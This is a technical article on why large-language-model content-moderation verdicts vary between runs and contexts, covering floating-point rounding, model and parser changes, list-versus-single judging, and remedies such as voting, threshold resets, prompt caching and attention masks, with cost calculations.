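The order of addition can change a total when each step is rounded. A calculator that keeps only three significant digits can give two answers for 1230 + 4 + 4, whose exact total is 1238. Adding from the left gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, so the order can change the last digits they keep. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

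The order of addition depends on how a chip divides its work among its cores. When a server has plenty of requests, each core can add up a whole sum for one request. When there are few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. In the example, a single core adding from the left gets 1230, while two cores, one adding the two 4s and the other holding the 1230, get 1240.

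These rounding differences slightly change the probabilities of "flag" and "pass", which can change the verdict when the two are nearly equal. When the model judges a list, each verdict becomes part of the input for the next, so one rounding difference can affect the verdicts on several messages.

Xie and Alanwar computed the same probabilities in two ways that should have given identical results, but the probabilities of nearly tied ratings differed by up to 0.10. In one of the 24 trial cases they kept, a probability differed by 0.47 even though the ratings were not nearly tied.

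Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a language model's answers to the other requests a server processes at the same time. It rejects the common explanation that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order. When it multiplied the same two tables of random numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the result was identical every time. In another test, it multiplied one row of a table alone and then with the rest of the table, and the result for that row changed. A server given exactly the same set of requests will therefore repeat its answers, but a customer cannot arrange this because other customers send requests too.

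If a platform judges messages alone at night and in lists at midday, the traffic differs as well as the presentation. Alternating the two presentations through the day avoids this problem. For the same reason, two runs in one quiet hour may agree more than the platform's verdicts normally would.

Thinking Machines Lab published replacements for the operations that contain these sums, which keep the order of addition constant. LMSYS built on them to add a new mode to SGLang, a free program for running language models. Its developers repeated one prompt 50 times in groups of different sizes. The normal mode produced three or four different outputs, and the new mode produced only one. In a harder test with pieces of a long text, the normal mode produced up to 18. Two outputs can differ in wording and still contain the same verdict, so these counts are not flip rates.

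The new mode slowed the model by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. It also lets a tester fix the random draws with a *seed*, a number that determines their sequence, so that answers repeat even above temperature 0. At its release, it did not support models that use only some of their parts for each token, a common design for large models. vLLM's documentation for a similar mode once listed only recent Nvidia chips, but now also covers older Nvidia chips and chips from AMD and Intel. A platform that runs its own moderation model can use these modes, but a customer of a commercial service depends on what the provider has switched on.

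*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips a model runs on can alter its responses. The problem is worst in models that reason before answering, because a small difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

### A changed model or a changed parser

Providers often sell a model under a name without a date, and can later change which model that name refers to. When Temkit used the name "deepseek-chat", for example, its requests went to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Temkit found no dated version to request for two Claude models, so a later test under the same names may reach different models.

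Replacing the model can change far more verdicts than rounding does. Kumar and colleagues gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 the same prompts and the same Reddit comments, half of which human moderators had removed. In the median community, the share of removed comments that the model flagged fell from 63% with the March version to 40% with the June version, while the share of its flags that were correct rose from 75% to 83%. These medians imply that the share of all comments flagged fell from about 42% to about 24%. A platform that requested the model by an undated name would have seen the same drop without changing anything.

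The last step is the *parser*, the software that turns the model's text into a verdict. A parser always gives the same verdict for the same text, but a new version may give a different one. When Temkit replaced the parser that was biased towards "no", 2.2% of about 76,000 stored answers switched from "no" to "yes" without any new calls to a model. That change is as large as most measured effects of rounding.

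### Measured noise floors

Researchers have measured noise floors in several ways.

| Study | Task and setting | Difference between runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Alanwar | Harm and grading; five open models, lists of 25, greedy decoding | Prompts sent one at a time instead of together | 0.5–2.1% of verdicts changed |
| Xie and Alanwar | Star ratings; same setting | Prompts sent one at a time instead of together | 0.1–0.4% changed |
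| Xie and Alanwar | Harm and grading; same setting | Another type of chip | 0.4–2.8% changed |
| Xie and Alanwar, earlier study | Harm in two collections of Chinese comments; the closed model Jev, 16 comments per request | Same requests sent again | 1.7% and 1.5% changed |
| Yue and Vance | Toxicity of about 60,700 news comments; Claude Haiku 5.5 | Comments relabelled in a later batch | 2.4% changed |
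| Temkit | Code, forum comments and meals judged alone; 12 models, temperature 1 | Ten runs | 96.9% mean agreement |

If Temkit's agreement figure is the share of ten answers that match the most common one, as it was in Temkit's pilot test, a mean of 96.9% corresponds to a flip rate (how often two single runs disagree) of between about 3% and 6%, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the items. For example, an item that gets nine "yes" answers and one "no" has 90% agreement, but two of its ten answers picked at random differ 20% of the time.

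Yue and Vance's figure is ambiguous in another way, because "2.4% of flags" could mean 2.4% of the flagged comments or 2.4% of all comments. Their Cohen's kappa of 0.93 shows that it means all comments. Haiku flags about 22% of comments, so two unrelated sets of flags would disagree on 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or 34%, of them. Kappa is one minus the observed disagreement divided by this chance disagreement, and 1 − 2.4/34 is 0.93. If as many comments lost a flag as gained one, about one flagged comment in 18 lost its flag in the second run.

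The tasks also differ in how many borderline items they contain. Xie and Alanwar's models, prompts and chips were alike for harm and star ratings, but fewer verdicts changed for star ratings, where few items were borderline for the models. The rate of change also depends on what counts as a verdict. In the harm task, sending prompts one at a time changed the flag for 0.9% to 2.1% of comments and the written harm level, on a scale of 0 to 4, for 2.2% to 4.8%.

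The rows also differ in what causes the variation. Rounding can change the results of greedy decoding on the same chip, but random sampling can't, whereas both can affect Temkit's ten runs. Xie and Alanwar also asked for ratings without reasoning, so their figures may be too low for a moderator that reasons first. A platform therefore has to measure its noise floor by repeating its own prompts with its own model and messages, rather than subtracting a figure in the table from its flip rate.

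Still, all the flip rates in the table are well below what Xie and Alanwar found. Their smaller models changed 13% to 16% of their harm verdicts when they were given a new random list, and rounding cannot explain most of those changes.

### Repeatable but inconsistent verdicts

A moderator is repeatable if the same prompt always gets the same verdict. It is consistent if a message also gets that verdict when irrelevant parts of the prompt change. A moderator can be repeatable without being consistent, as Xie and Alanwar's example of the student's answer about an organism's optimum shows. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct with probability 0.97 when it judged the answer alone, but partially correct with probability near 1 when the answer appeared in one random list. Rewording the instruction in that list did not change the mark.

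If the software drew the mark at random from these probabilities, two runs of the message alone would differ about 6% of the time, and two runs of the list would almost never differ. A tester who only repeated prompts would therefore call the grader reliable in both settings, even though a run of the message alone and a run of the list would differ about 97% of the time. Temkit's five forum comments whose verdicts completely reversed show the same pattern in a conversation.

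A moderator's results can also vary from run to run when context has no effect. For example, it might flag a message in half of all runs, whether the message appears alone or in any list.

Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but can make them depend more on the surrounding messages. If neighbouring messages lower the probability of a flag from 0.6 to 0.4, the flag rate falls by 20 points at temperature 1, but from 98% to 2% at temperature 0.1. Temkit tried three temperatures with GPT-4.1 Nano on code review. After a history of mostly "no" answers, the share of "no" fell by 28 points at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 and by 11 points at temperature 1. The difference between temperatures could be chance, but this result is no reason to expect a low temperature to reduce context effects.

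The confusion would do the most harm in appeals. If Ana complains and the platform reruns the stored list, a repeatable moderator will flag her message again, even if the other messages in the list caused the flag. To check whether they did, the platform has to judge her message without them.

### What a test must record

Repeating a test requires the exact model. For open models, Xie and Alanwar give the code identifying each uploaded version. Some commercial services return a fingerprint with an answer, a code that identifies the system that produced it. Researchers should record this fingerprint when they receive the answer, along with the model's dated version. Temkit collected most responses in mid-March 2026 but captured the published fingerprints on May 26, so those fingerprints cannot prove which system answered in March.

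The record also needs the full prompts, including the policy, the order of the messages and their labels. A seed for the random arrangement is useful but can fail. Temkit's program derived its seeds from a Python function that gives different values each time a program starts. After a crash, two copies of the program ran at once and produced 2,186 duplicate results for one Qwen model from different seeds. Depending on which duplicates the analysis keeps, the measured effect for that model ranges from 0.10 standard deviations, which could be chance, to 0.22, which is very unlikely to be chance. Saving the finished order of the messages avoids relying on a seed.

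The record should also include the decoding settings: the temperature, any sampling seed, the limit on answer length and whether the model could reason before answering. A platform that runs its own model should add the chip and software version. Even then, a sampling seed guarantees the same answer only if the software also controls how the model's calculations are rounded.

Raw answers are the most valuable part to save, because nobody can recover them once a provider withdraws a model. Temkit could correct the biased parser only because the original texts were still available. Saved probabilities also let a later reader find near ties or try another threshold. Xie and Alanwar plan to release verdicts, probabilities and answers for their harm and grading experiments, but not the data from their study of Chinese comments. Others would then be able to recalculate the 0.5% to 2.1% in the table,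 but not the 1.7% and 1.5% from the Chinese comments.

### Arbitrary verdicts and fairness

Chance also affects a moderation model during training, which usually starts from random numbers and shows the examples in a random order. Two models trained on the same data can therefore be equally accurate but disagree about individual messages. Xie and Alanwar note that *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) traced arbitrary moderation verdicts to this randomness.

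Repeating a prompt cannot reveal this kind of chance. Suppose one of two equally accurate moderators flags "You're dead tomorrow" and the other passes it, and the platform happens to use the first. It will flag the sentence every time, whether Ana or anyone else writes it. Everyone gets the same treatment, unlike people whose messages land in different lists, but neither the policy nor the message explains why the sentence was flagged rather than passed.

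Borderline messages have to be decided one way or the other, and human moderators disagree about them too. But a model's quirks affect the whole platform, while a human moderator's affect only the messages that person reviews. People whose ordinary way of talking is close to the model's threshold will also get arbitrary verdicts more often than others.

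## Ways to make verdicts consistent and what they cost

If a platform wants Ana's message to get the same verdict whatever strangers post, it can judge her message several times and combine the results, or judge it without the strangers' messages. Researchers have mostly tried the first approach because sending the policy with every message used to be expensive. Providers now charge much less for repeated instructions, so the second approach costs less than it did.

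### Voting over several orders

In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) shuffled each list several times, had the model judge it in each shuffled order, and took the most common answer for each item. They tested this on general language tasks. With 64 yes-or-no reading questions per prompt, GPT-4 answered 72.8% correctly in one round and 86.3% with a vote over nine rounds, compared with 90.6% when given one question at a time.

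Nine rounds use nine times as many tokens as one, and could use more than asking every question separately. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model label each answer "confident" or "not confident", and dropped a question once it got the same confident answer twice in a row. With 32 questions per prompt and up to five rounds, GPT-4 was as accurate as when it was asked one question at a time, and used 28% of the input tokens.

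Early stopping is riskier in moderation because even a confident verdict can depend on the neighbouring messages, and both confident answers come from lists with largely the same neighbours. As the easy messages drop out, a borderline message would also end up surrounded by other borderline messages.

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy but not flips. Xie and Alanwar measured flips by comparing majority verdicts between the two random divisions, using the runs in which the five smaller models judged every list in nine orders. Majority verdicts over three orders flipped 71% to 76% as often as verdicts from single lists. The figure was 60% to 69% for five orders and 52% to 60% for nine. For Qwen3-8B on harm, the flip rate fell from 14.1% with single lists to 7.6% with votes over nine orders.

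A majority vote over several orders of the same list cannot remove the effect of which other messages are in the list. It reduces the effect of order, but does little for the closest calls. Suppose a moderator flags a message in 10% of orders. Two single verdicts on it differ 18% of the time, while two majority votes, each over nine random orders, differ less than 0.2% of the time. If the moderator flags the message in 40% of orders, voting only reduces disagreement from 48% to 39%.

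Xie and Alanwar calculate that nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips even if the choice of neighbours had no effect. Averaging the language model's probabilities should in theory work better, because it keeps the information about how close each call was, but in their runs it left 49% to 60% of the flips. They also predict from their model that, with unlimited reorderings, 4.5% to 8.9% of items would still get different verdicts in two lists.

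### Voting over different lists

A platform can instead put the message in a new random list each time, so that the vote averages over the neighbouring messages as well as their order. This seems to work slightly better for the same number of prompts. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, two majority votes, each taken over three random lists, disagreed on 7.6% to 13.7% of items. When each vote was taken over three orders of a single list, with a different list for each vote, they disagreed on 8.4% to 16.1%. Voting over orders was not better for any combination of model and task. The two sets of results come from separate runs on different chips, so small differences between them mean little.

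Taking a majority vote over several lists does not reliably reproduce the verdict that a message gets alone. After fifteen lists, the majority verdict still differed from that verdict for 8.4% to 17.8% of messages. Average disagreement fell from 16.0% with one list to 12.6% with fifteen, and barely changed after the ninth.

A majority vote over random lists converges on the verdict the moderator usually gives in lists. If a moderator flags a message alone but in only 30% of lists, one random list contradicts the verdict given alone 70% of the time, and a majority of fifteen contradicts it 95% of the time. In such a case, adding lists makes the verdict more repeatable but also more likely to contradict the one given alone. This is a fault only if the verdict given alone is better, and for some models and tasks the human labels matched the list verdicts more often.

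### Resetting the threshold

When a moderator flags fewer messages because it judges them in lists, an obvious fix is to lower the probability threshold for flagging until the flag rate returns to its previous level. This takes very little extra work, because the platform only has to judge a sample of messages both alone and in lists. It requires the model's probabilities or a finely graded score, since a yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to lower.

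Resetting the threshold works to the extent that judging messages in a list shifts every score by the same amount. Xie and Alanwar applied the reset to each of the fifteen lists before taking the majority. On harm, disagreement with the verdicts on messages judged alone fell from 17.8% to 8.9% for the small Gemma and from 17.6% to 9.8% for Granite, the two models whose flag rates had dropped most. For the other three, the reset changed the harm figures by at most 0.3 percentage points. It did not help Jev, the closed model, either. These results are close to the best case, because the researchers set each threshold on the same items they then tested.

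A correct overall flag rate can still hide differences between groups. In the earlier study, the small Gemma's flag rate fell by 23 percentage points for comments about race and 14 for comments about religion, so a single new threshold for all comments may not restore both rates.

### One message per prompt, with stored instructions

Judging each message in its own prompt prevents the verdict from being affected by neighbouring messages, their order, the message's position among them, or the verdicts on other messages. Verdicts still vary from run to run and with the wording of the instruction. When Xie and Alanwar reworded the instruction for comments judged alone, 3.1% to 5.3% of the smaller models' harm verdicts changed.

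*Prompt caching* makes it cheaper to repeat the policy in every prompt. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Only the instructions are shared, so no message can influence another.

As before, S is the number of tokens in the instructions, L is the number of tokens in one message, and k is the number of messages in a list. The price of a stored token as a fraction of the normal price is c. The table gives Xie and Alanwar's formulas for the input cost of one message, measured in full-price tokens. The example uses S = 2,000, L = 40, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

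| Arrangement | Cost per message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, nothing stored | S + L | 2,040 |
| Alone, instructions stored | cS + L | 240 |
| In a list, nothing stored | S/k + L | 120 |
| In a list, instructions stored | cS/k + L | 48 |

Storing the instructions cuts the cost of judging each message alone by 88%, but that is still twice the cost of judging the messages in a list without storage and five times the cost of judging them in a list with it. Storage also makes voting hard to justify. A vote over five orders of the list with stored instructions costs 5 × 48 = 240, the same as judging every message alone, and leaves most of the flips.

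Judging messages alone with storage becomes cheaper than judging them in a list without it once c is below 1/k, which is 0.04 for lists of 25. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a c of 0.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, 0.05 for two larger models and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2. At a c of 0.025, judging alone costs 90 units in the example. But Fable's normal input price is 80 times Haiku's, so a platform would not choose it for the discount. On Haiku, at $0.10 per million input tokens, judging a billion messages a month with storage would cost $24,000 alone and $4,800 in lists. For a platform that runs its own model, c is close to zero, so separate prompts cost about as much as lists.

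These sums leave out the first write to storage and all output. Haiku's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so a ten-token answer adds 50 units. Lists reduce this cost if the model names only the violations, because harmless messages then need no output.

The savings also depend on some details that are easy to get wrong:

- The shared text has to come first. In the sample code of Anthropic's moderation guide, the message comes before the list of categories, so almost nothing could be reused until a developer reversed the order.
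- The shared text has to be long enough. Anthropic stores nothing shorter than 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, and returns no error when a prompt is too short. The guide's sample code uses Claude Haiku 4.5, whose minimum is 4,096, so the 2,000 tokens in the example would be charged in full every time.
- The developer has to mark the end of the instructions as the place where storage stops. If the mark is after the message, the service stores a new text for every request at 1.25 times the normal price and never reuses it. The example then costs 2,550 units per message, more than with no storage.

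OpenAI sets the minimum prompt length for caching at 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, and notes that lengthening a short prompt can save money. Judging a 40-token message with a 500-token policy costs 540 units. If the platform adds definitions and examples until the policy reaches 1,024 tokens, and reuses it many times at a tenth of the price, the cost per message falls to about 142 units. The added text can change verdicts, so the platform has to test the longer policy first.

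### Hiding messages from one another

A platform that controls the model can also put many messages in one prompt and still have the model judge each one separately. It does this with an *attention mask*, which determines which earlier tokens the model can use when it processes each token. In a prompt with 25 messages, the mask can restrict the model to the policy and the twelfth message when it processes the twelfth message.

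This makes verdicts separable only under two conditions. First, the same restriction must apply to the verdict, so that it draws only on the policy and its own message, not on other verdicts. The method of McIlroy-Young and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its answer draws on every item. Second, the message's label and position numbers must not depend on its slot. Otherwise, moving a message from third to twentieth place could change its verdict, even though the verdict draws on no other message.

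*One Pass, Any Order* tested the mask and shared position numbers, separately and together, in a small Llama model that ranked films. The researchers measured how well the rankings from different input orders agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.886 with ordinary training, 0.539 with shared position numbers alone, 0.919 with the mask alone, and 0.988 with both. In theory the last figure should be 1, and rounding may explain the difference. Ranking quality fell from 0.849 to 0.817, perhaps because the model could no longer compare the films with each other. The researchers trained their models with the mask in place, so adding one to an existing moderator may not work as well.

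Ranking needs only a score for each item, but a moderator usually writes an answer. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) describes a way to write many answers in one prompt. The model produces the first token of every answer in a single step, then every second token, and so on, while a mask keeps the questions from affecting one another. This is meant to give each answer the same probabilities it would have in a separate prompt.

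Customers of commercial services generally cannot change a model's attention mask. A platform that runs its own model can, but it can keep messages just as separate with ordinary software by storing the policy and sending each message in its own prompt, so the main reason to use a mask is speed. A tester can check a mask by replacing all of a message's neighbours and confirming that none of the message's probabilities changes by more than rounding error.

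### One target with its own conversation

Complete isolation protects Ana from strangers' messages, but it also hides Ben's boast, which explains hers.

One way to keep the useful context is to give each target message its own prompt. The prompt starts with the stored policy, followed by the earlier messages from the same chat, labelled by speaker, and then the target. It ends by asking for a verdict on the target only. Because the prompt leaves out other chats and the moderator's earlier verdicts, the verdict can depend only on the policy, the target and its conversation, apart from noise.

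With ten earlier messages of 40 tokens each, the example costs 200 + 440 = 640 units per target, compared with 240 for the target alone. Storing the conversation as well reduces this to 290 units, plus a few tokens for the closing question. Anthropic explains that each new request in a growing conversation can read the earlier part from storage and write only what is new, so the 290 units consist of 0.1 × (2,000 + 400) for reading and 1.25 × 40 for writing the new message.

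The discount applies only if the beginning of the transcript stays the same. If the software always sends the last ten messages, the oldest one drops out each time, and nothing after the policy matches the stored text. Letting the transcript grow avoids this, and even with 97 earlier messages it costs no more than a fresh window of ten. The instruction that identifies the target should also come after the transcript, because a tag around the target would have to be removed when the next message arrived, which would change the stored text. The saving is smaller in a quiet chat because Anthropic's default storage lasts five minutes from the last use. A longer transcript can also include more irrelevant talk, so the platform should find out how much context improves its verdicts before considering the discount.

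Researchers have tested only parts of this design. Yue and Vance found that even relevant context can lead models to flag harmless replies, and She et al. found that irrelevant text can change verdicts even when the prompt marks which message to judge. The software therefore has to leave irrelevant text out, which is difficult in a busy chat room. The full design still needs to be tested on live chat, by adding both relevant and irrelevant messages and checking whether only the relevant ones change the verdict.

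Judging every message alone first, then adding the conversation only for flagged messages, would take less compute. That would clear Ana, but it would miss violations spread over several harmless-looking messages, such as the split phone number. Parallel decoding might eventually reduce the compute needed for the full design too. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding* includes an example with two contexts and two questions about each, in which the mask hides the other context and the other questions from each question. If each context were a conversation and each question a target message, one prompt could cover several chats without mixing them. The method was built for answering questions, so it would need to be tested on moderation.

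### Checks for a platform that has to use lists

Some platforms will still use lists because their volume is very high or their policy is too short to store. A reasonable test on their own traffic is to judge each of 1,000 recent messages alone twice, divide the messages at random into lists of 25 in two different ways, judge both sets of lists, and then judge one set again. At the prices in the example, the input for this test costs about six cents on Claude Haiku 5.5.

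This gives one flip rate between judging messages alone and judging them in lists, and another between two random lists, each with its own noise floor. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's verdicts that Xie and Alanwar found changed. Their reworded instruction is a stricter baseline than a repeated run.

| Comparison | Harm | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and in a list | 14.0 | 4.7 |
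| Alone, instruction reworded | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Two random lists | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| Same list, instruction reworded | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Same list, sent separately instead of together | 1.1 | 0.4 |

For harm, both flip rates are far above every baseline, so a platform with these results should judge each message separately. For star ratings, the differences are 2 to 3 points, which may be acceptable when nobody's account depends on the outcome. Before it sees the results, the platform should decide how large a difference it will accept.

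The remedy also depends on which of the two rates is high. If verdicts change when a message is judged in a list instead of alone, but rarely change between two random lists, the moderator is reacting to the list format rather than to particular neighbours, and a new threshold may remove much of the difference. If verdicts also change between random lists, a new threshold cannot prevent those changes, so the platform has to judge each message in several lists and take a vote, or stop using lists. Where few messages are flagged, the platform should also measure the share of flags that disappear, because even a flip rate below 1% can affect a large share of the flags.

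A moderator can also screen messages in lists first, then judge each flagged message again in its own prompt. If 3% of messages get a flag, as Anthropic assumes in its cost estimate, the cost in the example rises from 48 units per message to about 55, or to 67 if the second prompt includes ten earlier messages from the chat. The second verdict protects people from flags that only the list produced, but it cannot recover flags that the list suppressed. For the small Gemma on harm, which lost about 19 flags per hundred comments in lists and gained about one, it would have corrected almost none of the difference. Such a moderator needs a much lower threshold in the first stage, and comparing its list verdicts with verdicts given alone can show how low.
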